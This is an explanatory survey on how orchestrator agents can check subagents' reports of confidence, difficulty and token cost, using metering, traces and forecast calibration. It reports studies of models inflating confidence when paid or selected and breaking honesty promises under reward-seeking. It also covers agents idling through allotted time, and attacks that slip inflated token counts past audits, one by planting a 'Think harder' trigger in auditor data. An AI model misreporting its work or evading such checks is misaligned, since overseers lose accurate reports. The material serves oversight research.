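# How far an orchestrator can trust AI subagents' reports of difficulty, confidence and cost

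## What subagents report, and why a report can be wrong

An agent here is a language model that can use tools and act over many steps. An orchestrator is an agent that plans a job, hands its parts to other agents, called subagents, and combines the results. It relies on the subagents' reports to decide how much computation each part gets, which parts need a second attempt and when the job is finished.

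Language models read and write text in tokens, units that are often shorter than a word, and providers bill most computation by the token. A model's context is the text it has in view at a given moment, including its instructions, earlier messages and the files it has opened. A budget is a cap on what the whole job may use. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) counts the tokens agents read as well as those they generate, so a long report uses up budget twice, once when the subagent writes it and again when the orchestrator reads it. The report then stays in the orchestrator's context. Garg (2026), in *The Orchestrator's Tax*, argues that this matters more, because everything in the context competes for the model's attention at every later step.

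### One job and three subagents

Suppose an orchestrator has 200,000 tokens to change an online shop's payment provider. It splits the job among three subagents and, before work starts, asks each one to estimate how hard its part is, how likely it is to succeed and how many tokens it will need.

| Subagent | Task | Stated difficulty | Stated chance of success | Stated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
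| A | Rewrite the checkout code | Hard | 70% | 90,000 tokens |
| B | Convert the stored order records | Moderate | 90% | 60,000 tokens |
| C | Update the customer help pages | Easy | 95% | 30,000 tokens |

The subagents' token estimates add up to 180,000, which leaves 20,000 for the orchestrator's own reading and for combining the parts. If the three parts succeed or fail independently, the chance that all of them succeed is 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.95, or about 60%. Both figures depend on the reports being accurate. If A actually needs 130,000 tokens, the job will run out of tokens before it is done. If A's actual chance of success is 40%, the chance for the whole job drops to 34%, and the orchestrator should probably have given the checkout code to a stronger model. If B needs only 40,000 tokens, it leaves 20,000 unused that A could have had.

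Systems like this are in commercial use. Anthropic's *Multiagent orchestration*, the documentation for one of them, describes an agent that delegates tasks and reads what each subagent reports. All the agents share one set of files, but each works in its own thread with its own conversation history. The orchestrator can have up to 25 threads at a time and can ask a subagent follow-up questions after it reports. A developer can give the orchestrator specialist subagents or let it delegate to copies of itself. The developer can also cap the session's spending.

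An orchestrator sees little of a subagent's work unless it looks for more. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, a subagent in Claude Code, the company's programming tool, works in its own context, returns only a summary, and by default runs on the same model as the main conversation. The orchestrator doesn't receive the tool calls or intermediate results. Anthropic presents this as a benefit, because a subagent can go through dozens of files without filling the orchestrator's context. *AORCHESTRA* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system whose subagents return slightly more: a short summary of the result, any files or references they produced, and error messages or logs if they failed.

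### Kinds of report

Reports differ in when the subagent makes them. In a forecast, the subagent predicts something before or during the work, as A does when it states 70% and 90,000 tokens. A progress report describes the work so far. A lead agent can get one by checking back with the others partway through a job, as Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes. A completion report comes at the end and covers what the subagent did and whether it worked.

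An agent may not judge a task any better after spending more time on it. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents to estimate their chance of success before, during and after the work, and found them overconfident at every stage. Some agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded on 22% of tasks. Estimates made before the work tended to separate successes from failures better than reviews made afterwards, though the difference was not always significant.

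Reports also differ in whether anyone besides the subagent can observe what they describe. The software that runs the model can measure tokens used, elapsed time and the number of tool calls. Someone can also check whether B converted the order records, but only by opening the files or running a test. Nobody can check A's forecast of 90,000 tokens until the work is done and the tokens have been counted.

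Difficulty can't be measured directly. The same checkout code may be hard for one model and routine for another, and a high token count can mean a hard task or a wasteful worker. For the same reason, a token count doesn't show how many tokens a task needed. If a subagent asks for 60,000 tokens and uses 60,000, its usage matches its forecast even if 40,000 would have been enough. Budget officers in firms and governments know this problem as padding. Confidence is even harder to check. An outsider can compare many stated probabilities with what happened, but one success neither confirms nor refutes a single estimate of 70%.

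Garg had to separate metered facts from reported ones in a real session with four subagents working on a codebase. He asked the orchestrator to critique its own decision to delegate. It replied that checking on the running agents, which had pulled tens of thousands of tokens of raw transcript into its context, had used more tokens than all the subagents' duplicated work. Garg had no token count for each call, so he treated this ranking as a hypothesis. He did trust the running times (roughly twelve, seven and five and a half minutes for the three agents that had finished) and the fact that the transcripts had entered the context. An orchestrator cannot avoid relying on reports by reading everything its subagents do, because two or three transcripts of that size would use up a large part of a 200,000-token budget.

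Economists study this situation as the principal–agent problem, in which one party delegates work to another that knows more about it. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) applies the idea to orchestrators and gives three reasons why the orchestrator knows less. Each subagent has read things that the orchestrator has not. The orchestrator usually can't inspect the subagent's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, and they are very hard to interpret anyway. The subagent's reasoning is often hidden, or available only as an explanation composed afterwards. The paper also borrows the distinction between hidden information and hidden action, which fits the kinds of report above. Hidden information is what a subagent knows about itself or its task before it gets the work, which matters for forecasts, while hidden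 action is what it does once it has the work, which matters for completion reports, including claims of work it never did.

A report can be accurate and still leave out what the orchestrator needs. *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026) gives the example of a service center with twelve appointments and regular capacity for eleven, so that it needs one outside provider. A subagent that has read a provider list can give a true yes-or-no report on either whether one particular provider is free or whether any provider is free. If the answer is yes, the first report lets the coordinator complete the plan immediately, while the second means it must go back to the list to find out which provider is free.

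### Three causes of a false report

Suppose A's real chance of success is 40% but it reports 70%. This could happen in at least three ways, which call for different responses.

A may not know, perhaps because the checkout code depends on an old module that nobody mentioned and A has not yet opened. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) uses the term "honest mistakes" for errors where a model's internal state is as confident as its words. Agents do seem to know little about their own chances of success. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps and found that an agent's stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the number of steps the agent had taken.

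Training may also have biased what A reports. In that case, A has an internal signal of doubt, but its words don't match it. Yona and colleagues argue that current training favors answering over abstaining, so most leading models answer and risk being wrong. Their evidence comes from factual questions answered without tools, so applying it to a subagent that forecasts a day's programming is an extrapolation, though a natural one.

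Finally, a subagent may gain by misreporting. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) isolated this cause by telling a model its true odds on every task, which ruled out ignorance. The model then sent a high or low confidence signal to a simulated user, who decided whether to hand over the task. The model earned a fee whenever the user did so, whether or not the task succeeded. It signaled high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. It rarely understated its chances, signaling high confidence on 98% of the tasks it would probably complete.

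The causes matter because a correction that works for one can fail for another. Suppose the orchestrator learns from its records that A's forecasts run 30 points too high and starts subtracting 30. If the excess is a habit left by training, the corrected forecasts will be about right. If A gains from looking capable and can work out what the orchestrator is doing, it can add another 30. If A lacks information, the corrected forecasts will be right on average, but the orchestrator still won't know which tasks hide an old module. Even a hundred overconfident forecasts do not reveal the cause. In Arghal and colleagues' experiment, the model was already overconfident on mathematics questions before any fee was involved. Its average confidence was 82% and it got 73% correct, but those two numbers alone are not enough to tell whether the cause was missing information or a trained habit.

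### What a subagent can gain

A subagent has an incentive to misreport when a false report would lead to more of some outcome that its training or prompt has disposed it to bring about. An incentive in this sense requires neither money nor feelings, and a subagent can have one even if it is a copy of the agent it reports to. An experimenter can test for such an incentive by changing the outcome attached to the report, holding everything else fixed and seeing whether the report changes.

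One such outcome is reward in training. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's outputs and the training process adjusts the model toward outputs that score well. The model receives no reward once it is at work, but it keeps the dispositions it learned. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training and trained copies on invented documents. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, the other a grader that rewards honesty. Each copy then faced a task that it could finish only by breaking a promise of honesty to a supervisor. A version from late in the run broke the promise 87% of the time if its documents favored completion and 9% if they favored honesty. For an earlier version the figures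 were 40% and 24%. These were intermediate versions, so the rates are weak evidence about released models. But a fixed habit of overclaiming would not vary this much with beliefs about the grader. This is a concern for an orchestrator if its subagent was trained with graders that rewarded convincing reports of completion.

A subagent can also gain from being chosen for work. In some designs, subagents bid for tasks by stating their confidence. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes this arrangement and warns that language models often overestimate themselves and that bids should take track records into account. In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of the stakes alone. They froze a model's answer, evidence and initial confidence, then asked the same model to report its confidence again. The model reported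 confidence 0.218 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, when a higher report could get its answer selected than when nothing depended on the report.

A subagent can benefit from a larger budget even if it has no disposition to acquire tokens for their own sake. More tokens allow more attempts and checks, which improve its chance of finishing, and training tends to reward finishing. That is enough to explain why B requested 60,000 tokens when 40,000 would do.

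The last kind of gain is a goal written into the prompt. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026), agents received preferences over possible partners and submitted rankings to a matching procedure. Under one procedure that is open to manipulation, agents that misreported their rankings got more desirable partners. Under a more complicated one, misreporting often left them worse off. Orchestrators write their subagents' prompts, and an instruction such as "make sure the checkout code gets finished, whatever it takes" gives A a goal that does not apply to the other two parts of the job. Making A a copy of the orchestrator is therefore no safeguard, because the copy has the same weights but a different prompt and context. It probably also has the same trained biases, which would make the orchestrator a poor judge of them.

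It is less clear how often any of this happens in ordinary systems. Arghal and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues both stated the payoff in the prompt. Their results show that current models will distort a confidence report under that condition, but not that a subagent told only to update some help pages behaves as if being selected mattered to it.

### Calibration and discrimination

A set of forecasts can go wrong in two separate ways, through poor calibration or poor discrimination. Forecasts are well calibrated if events happen as often as the stated probabilities imply, so about 70% of the tasks given a 70% chance should succeed. Discrimination is how well the forecasts separate the tasks that succeed from the tasks that fail, and it is usually measured by AUROC. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains AUROC as a bet that a randomly drawn success had a higher forecast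 than a randomly drawn failure. AUROC is the share of such bets you would win, with ties counting as half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Take ten tasks, of which six succeed and four fail, and three forecasters.

| Forecaster | Forecasts for the six successes | Forecasts for the four failures | Calibrated? | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 60% for all | 60% for all | Yes | 0.5 |
| Inflated | 95% for all | 85% for all | No | 1 |
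| Two-level | 80% for four, 40% for two | 80% for one, 40% for three | Yes | 0.71 |

The constant forecaster is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling tasks apart. An orchestrator could set aside tokens for four retries but wouldn't know which four tasks would need them. The inflated forecaster's average forecast is 91% when only 60% of the tasks succeed, yet it ranks every success above every failure. The two-level forecaster is calibrated, since four of the five tasks it rates at 80% succeed and two of the five it rates at 40% do, and it discriminates moderately well. Of the 24 possible pairs of a success and a failure, the success has the higher forecast in 12, the two tie in 10 and the failure has the higher forecast in 2. Counting each tie as half gives (12 + 5) / 24, or 0.71.

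An orchestrator can repair poor calibration more easily than poor discrimination. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that inflating all of a model's confidences by the same amount leaves its AUROC unchanged. An orchestrator with good records can undo the inflation. After enough tasks, it would learn to read the inflated forecaster's 85% as a prediction of failure. No such adjustment will make the constant forecaster informative. Even with moderate discrimination, filtering out low-confidence answers can lose many correct ones. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model with the same AUROC of 0.71 and an error rate of 25%. A user had to discard 52% of its correct answers to cut the error rate to 5% this way.

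An incentive to misreport can make a model both more overconfident and worse at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. When Arghal and colleagues used real mathematics questions instead of stated odds, the prospect of the fee raised the model's overconfidence from about 10 points to 19. It also cut the gap in average confidence between right and wrong answers from 0.285 to 0.139. Answers given with 90% confidence or more were correct 87% of the time in neutral reports but 74% of the time with the fee in play, so a user who had learned from the neutral reports would trust the others too much.

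## Measuring tokens, time and work instead of asking

An orchestrator can learn how many tokens a subagent has used and how long it has been running without asking the subagent. The software around the subagent passes along every model request and tool call, so it can keep a meter, which is a record of tokens, time or actions that the subagent doesn't write itself. A meter covers only the past, so it can't replace a forecast, but it does establish some of the facts that a completion report covers and lets the orchestrator check old forecasts against the record.

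### What the software can record

Providers charge different rates for different types of tokens. A model keeps nothing between requests, so the software resends the whole conversation at every step. To make this cheaper, providers store recently processed text in a cache. Anthropic's *Track cost and usage*, part of the documentation for its agent-building software, lists separate counts for tokens written to the cache, which cost more than ordinary input, and tokens read from it, which cost less. Output tokens are also counted separately, and their count normally includes any reasoning the model writes before its answer.

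A subagent's token total depends heavily on which tokens are counted. Suppose subagent B, which converts a shop's order records, starts with 5,000 tokens of instructions, and each of its 20 steps adds 1,000 tokens to its context, counting both what it writes and what its tools return. The context holds 25,000 tokens at the end. But the software sends the whole context again at every step, from 5,000 tokens at the first to 24,000 at the last, for a total of 290,000 input tokens. If the cache works throughout, 266,000 of those are read from it at a lower price. If B had forecast 60,000 tokens, that would be more than double the final context but only about a fifth of the total input. An orchestrator therefore has to specify which count it wants when it asks for a forecast, and use the same count when it checks the result.

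The input token count may also mean different things in different logs. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does, and its *Gen AI* specifies that the input count should include cached tokens. Anthropic's usage record puts cached tokens in separate fields. Anyone comparing counts from two systems should first check whether each count includes cached tokens, because they can make up most of the input in a long run.

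Wall-clock time, the time from start to finish, is simpler to record, but it depends on how fast the provider's servers are, so a slow run is not necessarily a hard one. The software can also log the name and duration of each tool call. Since a subagent opens files by calling tools, the same log can show which files it opened if it keeps the details of each call, which it may not do by default. According to Anthropic's *Observability with OpenTelemetry*, the company's software exports durations, model names and tool names, but leaves out file paths and shell commands unless the developer turns them on, because they may contain sensitive data. Token counts can also be missing for failed or cancelled requests.

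### Which subagent used what

Developers use traces to divide the total among subagents. A trace is a tree of timed records called spans, with one span for each operation. Anthropic's software creates a span for every model request, including its token counts, and another for every tool call. An agent starts a subagent by making a tool call, and the subagent's spans nest under that call. A subagent's total is the sum over all the model requests beneath the call that started it. Pearce's *Inside the subagent trace file* describes how Claude Code also keeps separate files for subagents, with usage figures attached to the subagent's messages.

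Traces from different companies' software don't yet follow one settled format. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines a span for calling an agent, with fields for the agent's name, identifier and token usage. The document still has the status "Development" and recommends the token fields without requiring them. Anthropic labels its tracing a beta feature.

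Developers who read only the summary figures can misjudge how much a job used. In Anthropic's software, the `usage` field counts only the main agent's tokens. If the orchestrator in the online-shop job uses 20,000 tokens and its subagents use 180,000, that field shows a tenth of the real total. Another field covers all the agents but groups their usage by model. If A, B and C all run on the same model, developers can't tell from it that A used 40,000 tokens too many while B finished under budget. Anthropic also warns about counting the same usage twice when a model calls several tools at once, because the software then emits several messages with identical figures. The dollar amounts are estimates that the software calculates from a built-in price list, and they can differ from the bill. After a crash, the final record may contain only zeros.

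### The cost of reading the output back

A subagent's token count doesn't include the tokens the orchestrator uses to read its report and keep it in context. The subagent couldn't report that number even if asked, because it depends on how many more steps the orchestrator takes after the subagent finishes.

If the orchestrator fetches a raw transcript of 30,000 tokens, as in Garg's session, and then sends 20 more requests, the transcript adds 600,000 tokens of input, though most of them are billed at the cheaper cached price. A 1,000-token summary would add 20,000. Software can measure the added input by comparing the orchestrator's input count just before and just after a report arrives, subtracting what the orchestrator wrote in between, and multiplying by the number of requests that follow. Garg later added a rule against fetching a full transcript to answer a small question to his orchestrator's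 standing instructions.

He also noticed some waste. Two of his four subagents worked on the same part of the codebase, and each had to learn its architecture and testing conventions before it could start. An accurate meter on each subagent would have counted this reading correctly, but it would not have shown that one agent doing both tasks could have done the reading once.

### Asking an agent how long it took

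In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) tested whether a subagent's own account of how long it worked adds anything to such a log. They used Anthropic's Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. They took each agent's finished runs on 23 tasks and asked it how many minutes each run had taken. Ten tasks were difficult science questions from a test called GPQA, and the others involved work on a computer. The researchers measured the factor by which each estimate missed the true time, so answers of 20 minutes and 5 minutes are equally wrong for a ten-minute run.

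The agents' estimates were almost exact when they had a tool that gave the elapsed time. They also did well without the tool as long as they could see the ordinary session record. Sol's typical miss was then a factor of 1.07, or about 40 seconds in ten minutes. When the researchers removed timestamps and other time cues from the record, Sol's typical miss grew to a factor of 5.38, which for a ten-minute run means an estimate of either about 54 minutes or under two minutes. Fable and Astra missed by a factor of about 2.6. In 29 of its 46 replies, Astra gave no number until the researchers asked again for a best estimate.

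The figure of 5.38 overstates how far off Sol would be on a typical delegated task. Most of its error, and most of Astra's, came from the GPQA questions. Without them, the typical errors were 1.7 for Sol, 1.4 for Astra and 2.0 for Fable. One likely reason is that agents can guess the time from the number of steps they see, and a science question involves few. In a preliminary study with Claude Code, the number of visible events had a correlation of 0.91 with running time, though in Codex the correlation was only 0.52.

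The good estimates depended on information that a log already contains. Many of the agents searched their own transcripts for clock readings before they answered. If the log shows that B ran for twelve minutes, B's report of twelve minutes adds nothing, and if B reports a different time, the orchestrator should use the log. The experiment didn't cover tokens, but there is little reason to expect better estimates of them, since a model has no access to its own token count unless the software puts it into the context.

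### Time used and work done

Even an accurate meter can be a poor measure of how much a subagent accomplished. In its main part, AgentTime added an instruction to 222 tasks, telling the agent to work for the whole of a given period. Each agent did each task three times from scratch, usually with each period four times as long as the one before, such as 1.25, 5 and 20 minutes. A timer outside the agent's container, its isolated working environment, recorded how long it actually took.

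| Agent | Runs that ended within 5% of the requested time | Increase in running time when the request was 16 times longer | Tasks with the same score at the shortest and longest request |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 12.1 times | 64% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 5.0 times | 63% |
| Fable 5.1 | 4% | 1.9 times | 62% |

Measured by the clock, Astra was by far the best at using the time it was given. But of 158 Astra runs with transcripts clear enough to classify, 14 ended with the agent sleeping, meaning that it appeared to finish the task and then ran a command to wait. In another 74, it went back over earlier work. All 14 sleeping runs were among the 49 reviewed runs that ended on time and involved more than answering a question. Only 11 of those 49 were still changing the result, or waiting for a job the task needed, in the last fifth of the time.

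The agents were told to fill the period, some of the tasks were probably finished, and checking earlier work can be useful, so it would be a mistake to read this as cheating. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko caution that sleeping is not evidence of an attempt to evade monitoring. But an orchestrator that allotted an hour and saw an hour in the log would have no reason to suspect that the subagent had slept for part of it.

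Agents scored higher at the longest requested time than at the shortest on only 23% to 25% of tasks, depending on the agent. But the gain was sometimes large. On one computer-use task, Fable stopped with a score of 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and reached 100% when asked to work for 60. So an orchestrator can't tell from the length of a run alone whether the subagent gave up early or worked longer than the task needed.

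Several measures together are more informative than one. A sleeping agent uses time but hardly any tokens, so a long run with a low token count is worth checking, although a slow server or a long test can produce the same pattern. Tool-call counts can also mislead. On one GPQA question, Fable had its answer about 20 seconds into a requested 75, then kept calling the clock until the time was up. A log of tool calls would have made it look busy. The details of the calls would have revealed that it was only waiting, but Anthropic's software leaves those out by default, so a command to sleep for ten minutes looks the same as a test suite that takes ten minutes to run.

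### When the provider keeps the meter

The token counts in these logs usually come from the model's provider, which also charges for the tokens. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) shows why this gives the provider a motive to overstate them. The same text can be divided into tokens in more than one way. If a model generates the word "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus", the provider can report it as "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus" and charge for four. The customer receives the same word and can't tell how the model produced it.

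The provider's profit is the price of the tokens it reports, minus the cost of generating the real ones and any cost of working out the false report. When the price per token is fixed, reporting extra tokens brings in more money without requiring more generation. Artola Velasco and colleagues considered making providers disclose the probabilities with which the model chose each token, which would expose implausible divisions of the text into tokens. They proved that finding the longest division that still looks plausible is computationally hard, but a provider doesn't need the longest one to profit, and they built a quick method that finds profitable ones.

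The proposed remedy is to charge by the character. Suppose the bill adds up a price for each token, and every character is also a possible token. If a token costs less than its characters do separately, a provider gains by reporting the characters instead. If it costs more, a provider whose model wrote the characters one by one gains by reporting the combined token. The motive to misreport disappears only if every token costs the same as its characters combined. With one price for all characters, the bill depends on the length of the text, which the customer can count.

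Charging by the character changes which tokens are profitable, because a long token costs about as much to generate as a short one but now earns more. Artola Velasco and colleagues give a rule for setting the new price that keeps the provider's average profit margin the same. For example, if a provider charges $10 per million output tokens and its tokens average four characters, it would collect the same revenue at $2.50 per million characters.

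Charging by the character works for text that the customer can see. Many models also write long reasoning that the provider hides but charges for, and the provider could inflate the bill by inventing extra characters. Researchers have proposed ways to audit these hidden counts. *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attacked two of them, along with a third scheme for reasoning that the customer can read, and got inflated counts past all three.

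The first scheme, CoIn, requires the provider to commit to its hidden reasoning in blocks of 256 tokens. An auditor then samples blocks and scores whether their content makes sense and fits the answer. Hoque and colleagues repeated the real reasoning, which raised the count by 1,469% on average and would turn a $100 bill into about $1,569. An auditor could reject exact duplicates, but when the researchers added a few tokens to each copy, they still passed the audit with an increase of 687%.

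PALACE, the second scheme, uses the question and the answer to estimate how long the hidden reasoning should have been. It learns from examples that the provider supplies. The researchers added a trigger phrase, "Think harder", to a small share of those examples and gave them inflated counts. After that, including the phrase in an answer raised the auditor's estimate by 247% on average, and a provider could raise its reported count to match. Even with unaltered training examples, rewriting the answers in a longer style raised the estimates by 30%.

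The third is a running statistical test on reported counts, in which overcounts and undercounts can offset each other. Hoque and colleagues added 10,000 tokens to every tenth count and subtracted 41 from each of the others. Across 1,000 requests, the reported total was 50.85% too high, and the test never raised an alarm.

Each scheme failed because the auditor relied on evidence that the provider controlled. Limiting that control helps. When the CoIn auditor chose its scoring model only after the provider had committed to its blocks, the share of fabricated blocks that passed fell from 73% to at most 28%. Hoque and colleagues argue that a real solution has to count tokens where the provider can't alter the result, for instance in a sealed part of a processor that signs a receipt for the count. That would be enough for visible text, but a provider could still feed invented text through the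 counter and report it as hidden reasoning. For hidden reasoning, the receipt would also have to prove that the model generated the text, or a third party would have to run the request again. The researchers did not build such a system, and its cost at scale is unknown.

Both papers show what a dishonest provider could do, but not that any provider does it. The risk to an orchestrator depends on how it uses the counts. If a provider inflated everything by the same proportion, the counts would still show which of the orchestrator's subagents used more, but comparisons between providers would be wrong and the budget would run out early. Inflation on selected requests, as in the attack on the statistical test, would distort comparisons between subagents too. An operator that runs an open model on its own machines avoids the problem by doing the counting itself.

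The subagent can also have a stake in what the logs show. Logs that it can edit are no more reliable than its own reports, so they have to be kept where it can't write to them. In AgentTime, the agents could check the time from inside their containers but couldn't change the timer that recorded their runs. Anthropic's *Monitoring* describes a comparable arrangement for companies that use Claude Code. An administrator can fix the address the logs go to, and the software doesn't pass its export settings on to the commands that the agent runs. The administrator also has to lock the switches that turn logging on, because otherwise a setting on a developer's machine can turn it off.

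## Asking a subagent how likely it is to succeed

An orchestrator that wants to know whether a subagent will succeed at a task has to ask, because no log can show this before the task starts. It can ask before, during or after the work, and it can ask either the subagent itself or a copy of the same model that had no part in the work. It can ask whether the work is right or what is wrong with it. These choices change the answers, but the forecasts usually need correcting whichever the orchestrator picks.

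### Before, during or after the work

Kaddour and colleagues compared estimates made before, during and after the work on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming problems whose solutions change about four files on average. An agent attempted each problem, and fresh copies of the same model estimated its chance of success. One copy saw only the problem and the existing code, which it could read but not run. Another read the record of the work when it was a quarter, half and three quarters done. A third reviewed the finished change, and a fourth did the same but had instructions to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

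The table shows overconfidence, which is the average forecast minus the actual success rate in percentage points, followed by AUROC.

| Model | Actual success | Before the work | Review afterwards | Bug hunt afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | +35, 0.62 | +39, 0.58 | +26, 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | +77, 0.53 | +55, 0.51 | +40, 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | +37, 0.64 | +34, 0.55 | +20, 0.64 |

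GPT-5.2-Codex's forecasts after an ordinary review averaged 73%. Gemini's forecasts before starting work averaged 99%, which leaves almost no room to rank one task above another. Most errors were also overestimates. Across all the methods, 62% of forecasts for failed attempts were 70% or higher, while 11% of forecasts for successful attempts were below 30%.

All three models were slightly better at telling successes from failures before the work than in an ordinary review, but with only 100 tasks and as few as 22 successes, the difference could be chance. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.2-Codex's 0.62 runs from 0.50 to 0.75, so even that score may be no better than chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking change reassures the reviewer. In one task involving a web browser's dark-mode setting, the forecast before the work was 45%, because the agent would need to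 know an exact internal name. The reviewer saw tidy code and put the chance of success at 82%, but the change failed.

Estimates made during the work fell as the work went on, but by about as much in successful attempts as in failed ones. Claude's average dropped from 58% to 37% to 17%, ending below its actual success rate. The average forecasts for successful and failed attempts stayed within five percentage points of each other throughout, so an orchestrator that stopped runs when confidence dropped would have stopped successful runs along with failing ones. Gemini was a partial exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 at the first checkpoint to 0.64 at the later two.

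### The agent itself or a fresh copy

In those experiments the forecaster was always a fresh copy. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked the working agent itself. They gave ten models 499 programming tasks, allowed up to 70 tool calls per task, and requested a new estimate after every call. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they later completed, but it also rose slowly on tasks they later failed. For four of the ten models, a final estimate after submission distinguished successes from failures significantly better than the estimate after the first tool call. So the advantage of asking early, which was already weak, does not always hold.

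On research tasks, asking at the end works much better than asking partway through. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, had five open-weight models search the web for answers to hard questions and state their confidence at every step. The average AUROC was 0.85 at the last step but no more than 0.60 halfway through. The agents often abandoned one line of search for another, so an early estimate might describe a line that had nothing to do with the final answer. The gap was smaller for three models working at a command line, where earlier actions are harder to undo. Their AUROCs were 0.66 to 0.78 halfway through and 0.79 to 0.87 at the end.

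The results from asking after the work are hard to reconcile with those of Kaddour and colleagues, whose reviewers scored between 0.51 and 0.58. The models, the tasks and the information available to the forecaster all differed. An agent that has just found a page matching every clue in a question has good evidence that its answer is right. Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers could read a code change but not run it, so they had less evidence. None of these experiments compared a working agent with a fresh copy on the same question and task, so they can't settle which of the two an orchestrator should ask.

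Zhou and colleagues found that a model reports more confidence when its answer stands to be selected. A fresh copy that won't get the work lacks that incentive, but it might still favor work from its own model family. To test for that, Kaddour and colleagues had two models judge their own and each other's changes on 25 tasks. GPT-5.2-Codex gave its own changes an average 74% chance of success and Gemini's 51%. Gemini gave its own 72% and GPT's 91%. GPT's changes did succeed more often across the full set of tasks, so some of this difference may be justified. Both models were overconfident about both sets of changes, so using a judge from another company would not have fixed this.

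Li and colleagues also tested how an orchestrator can use a good final estimate. Flagging every research run that ended with confidence below 80% caught only 46% of all failures, but 95% of the flagged runs were failures. Raising the cutoff to 90% caught 76% of failures, and 88% of the flagged runs were failures. Restarting runs that ended below 90%, and telling the agent that its previous answer was probably wrong, produced more correct answers for the same number of steps than interrupting runs when confidence dropped partway.

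### Asking what is wrong

Telling a reviewer to look for bugs reduced overconfidence in all three models Kaddour and colleagues tested. In one task, a standard reviewer gave a one-line fix an 85% chance of success. A reviewer told to look for bugs noticed that another part of the program would drop the new data before it reached the user, and gave the fix a 25% chance. The fix failed. Reviews that looked for bugs cost an average of $0.52 per task, compared with $0.23 for standard reviews, because they took nearly twice as many steps.

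A reviewer told to find faults may give lower numbers to everything, so Kaddour and colleagues measured how far the instruction lowered forecasts for good and bad changes separately. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the drop was 11 points in one group and 12 in the other, so subtracting a constant would have worked as well without the extra expense. Forecasts from Gemini and Claude fell further for bad changes than for good ones, by 18 points against 5 for Gemini and 16 against 8 for Claude. This would mean the instruction helped them tell bad changes from good ones, but with so few tasks the differences could be due to chance.

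*Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) breaks the question up. A model split "the agent completed its task" into smaller claims, such as "the reported bug is gone" and "the change caused no new defects". It attached evidence from the record to each claim and estimated each claim's probability separately, and software multiplied the results. Five claims at 90% each give 59%, so the method lowers forecasts almost automatically. It improved calibration more reliably than discrimination. When the open model Qwen-3.8 27B judged finished programming work, calibration error fell from 0.18 to 0.09, but AUROC also fell, from 0.66 to 0.57. On two other sets of tasks, calibration error fell by more than two thirds and AUROC barely changed. Each estimate cost four to seven cents, less than either kind of review that Kaddour and colleagues priced.

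### Newer models and smaller ones

Newer models have replaced most of those tested by Kaddour and colleagues and by Barkan and colleagues, but forecasts about agent work have not clearly improved. When King and colleagues simply asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to judge finished runs by three other models, its AUROC was 0.57 on programming tasks, 0.54 on tasks that call for specialized skills and 0.50 on office workflows. Its calibration error on the office workflows was 0.58, and agents succeeded on 39% of them. Splitting the question into claims raised its AUROC to between 0.62 and 0.67.

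In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) tested ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, as reviewers of finished code. Half of the code was wrong, and the reviewers had to accept or reject each piece. They were right 53% of the time. The Claude, GLM and Kimi models accepted between 77% and 95% of the wrong code, while the three GPT models rejected between 41% and 58% of the correct code. The wrong code came from agents that had submitted it as finished, often after it passed their own tests, so its errors were harder to catch than a random sample of errors would be. But an orchestrator would face the same kind of error, since a subagent is likely to fix the mistakes it notices before reporting.

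Good calibration in answering questions does not carry over to agent work. Claude Opus 4.6 had a calibration error of 0.07 on the 200 questions in *ConfidenceBench* (2026), close to a human tester's 0.05.

Subagents are often small models because they are cheap. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compared two models of nine billion parameters with GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion. Each model estimated its chance of completing each command-line task from a description alone. The researchers then ran each task up to 32 times to measure the actual success rate.

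| Model | Success on TBLite | Overconfidence on TBLite | Success on Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Overconfidence on Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 13 points | 62% | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 22 points | 32% | 24 points |
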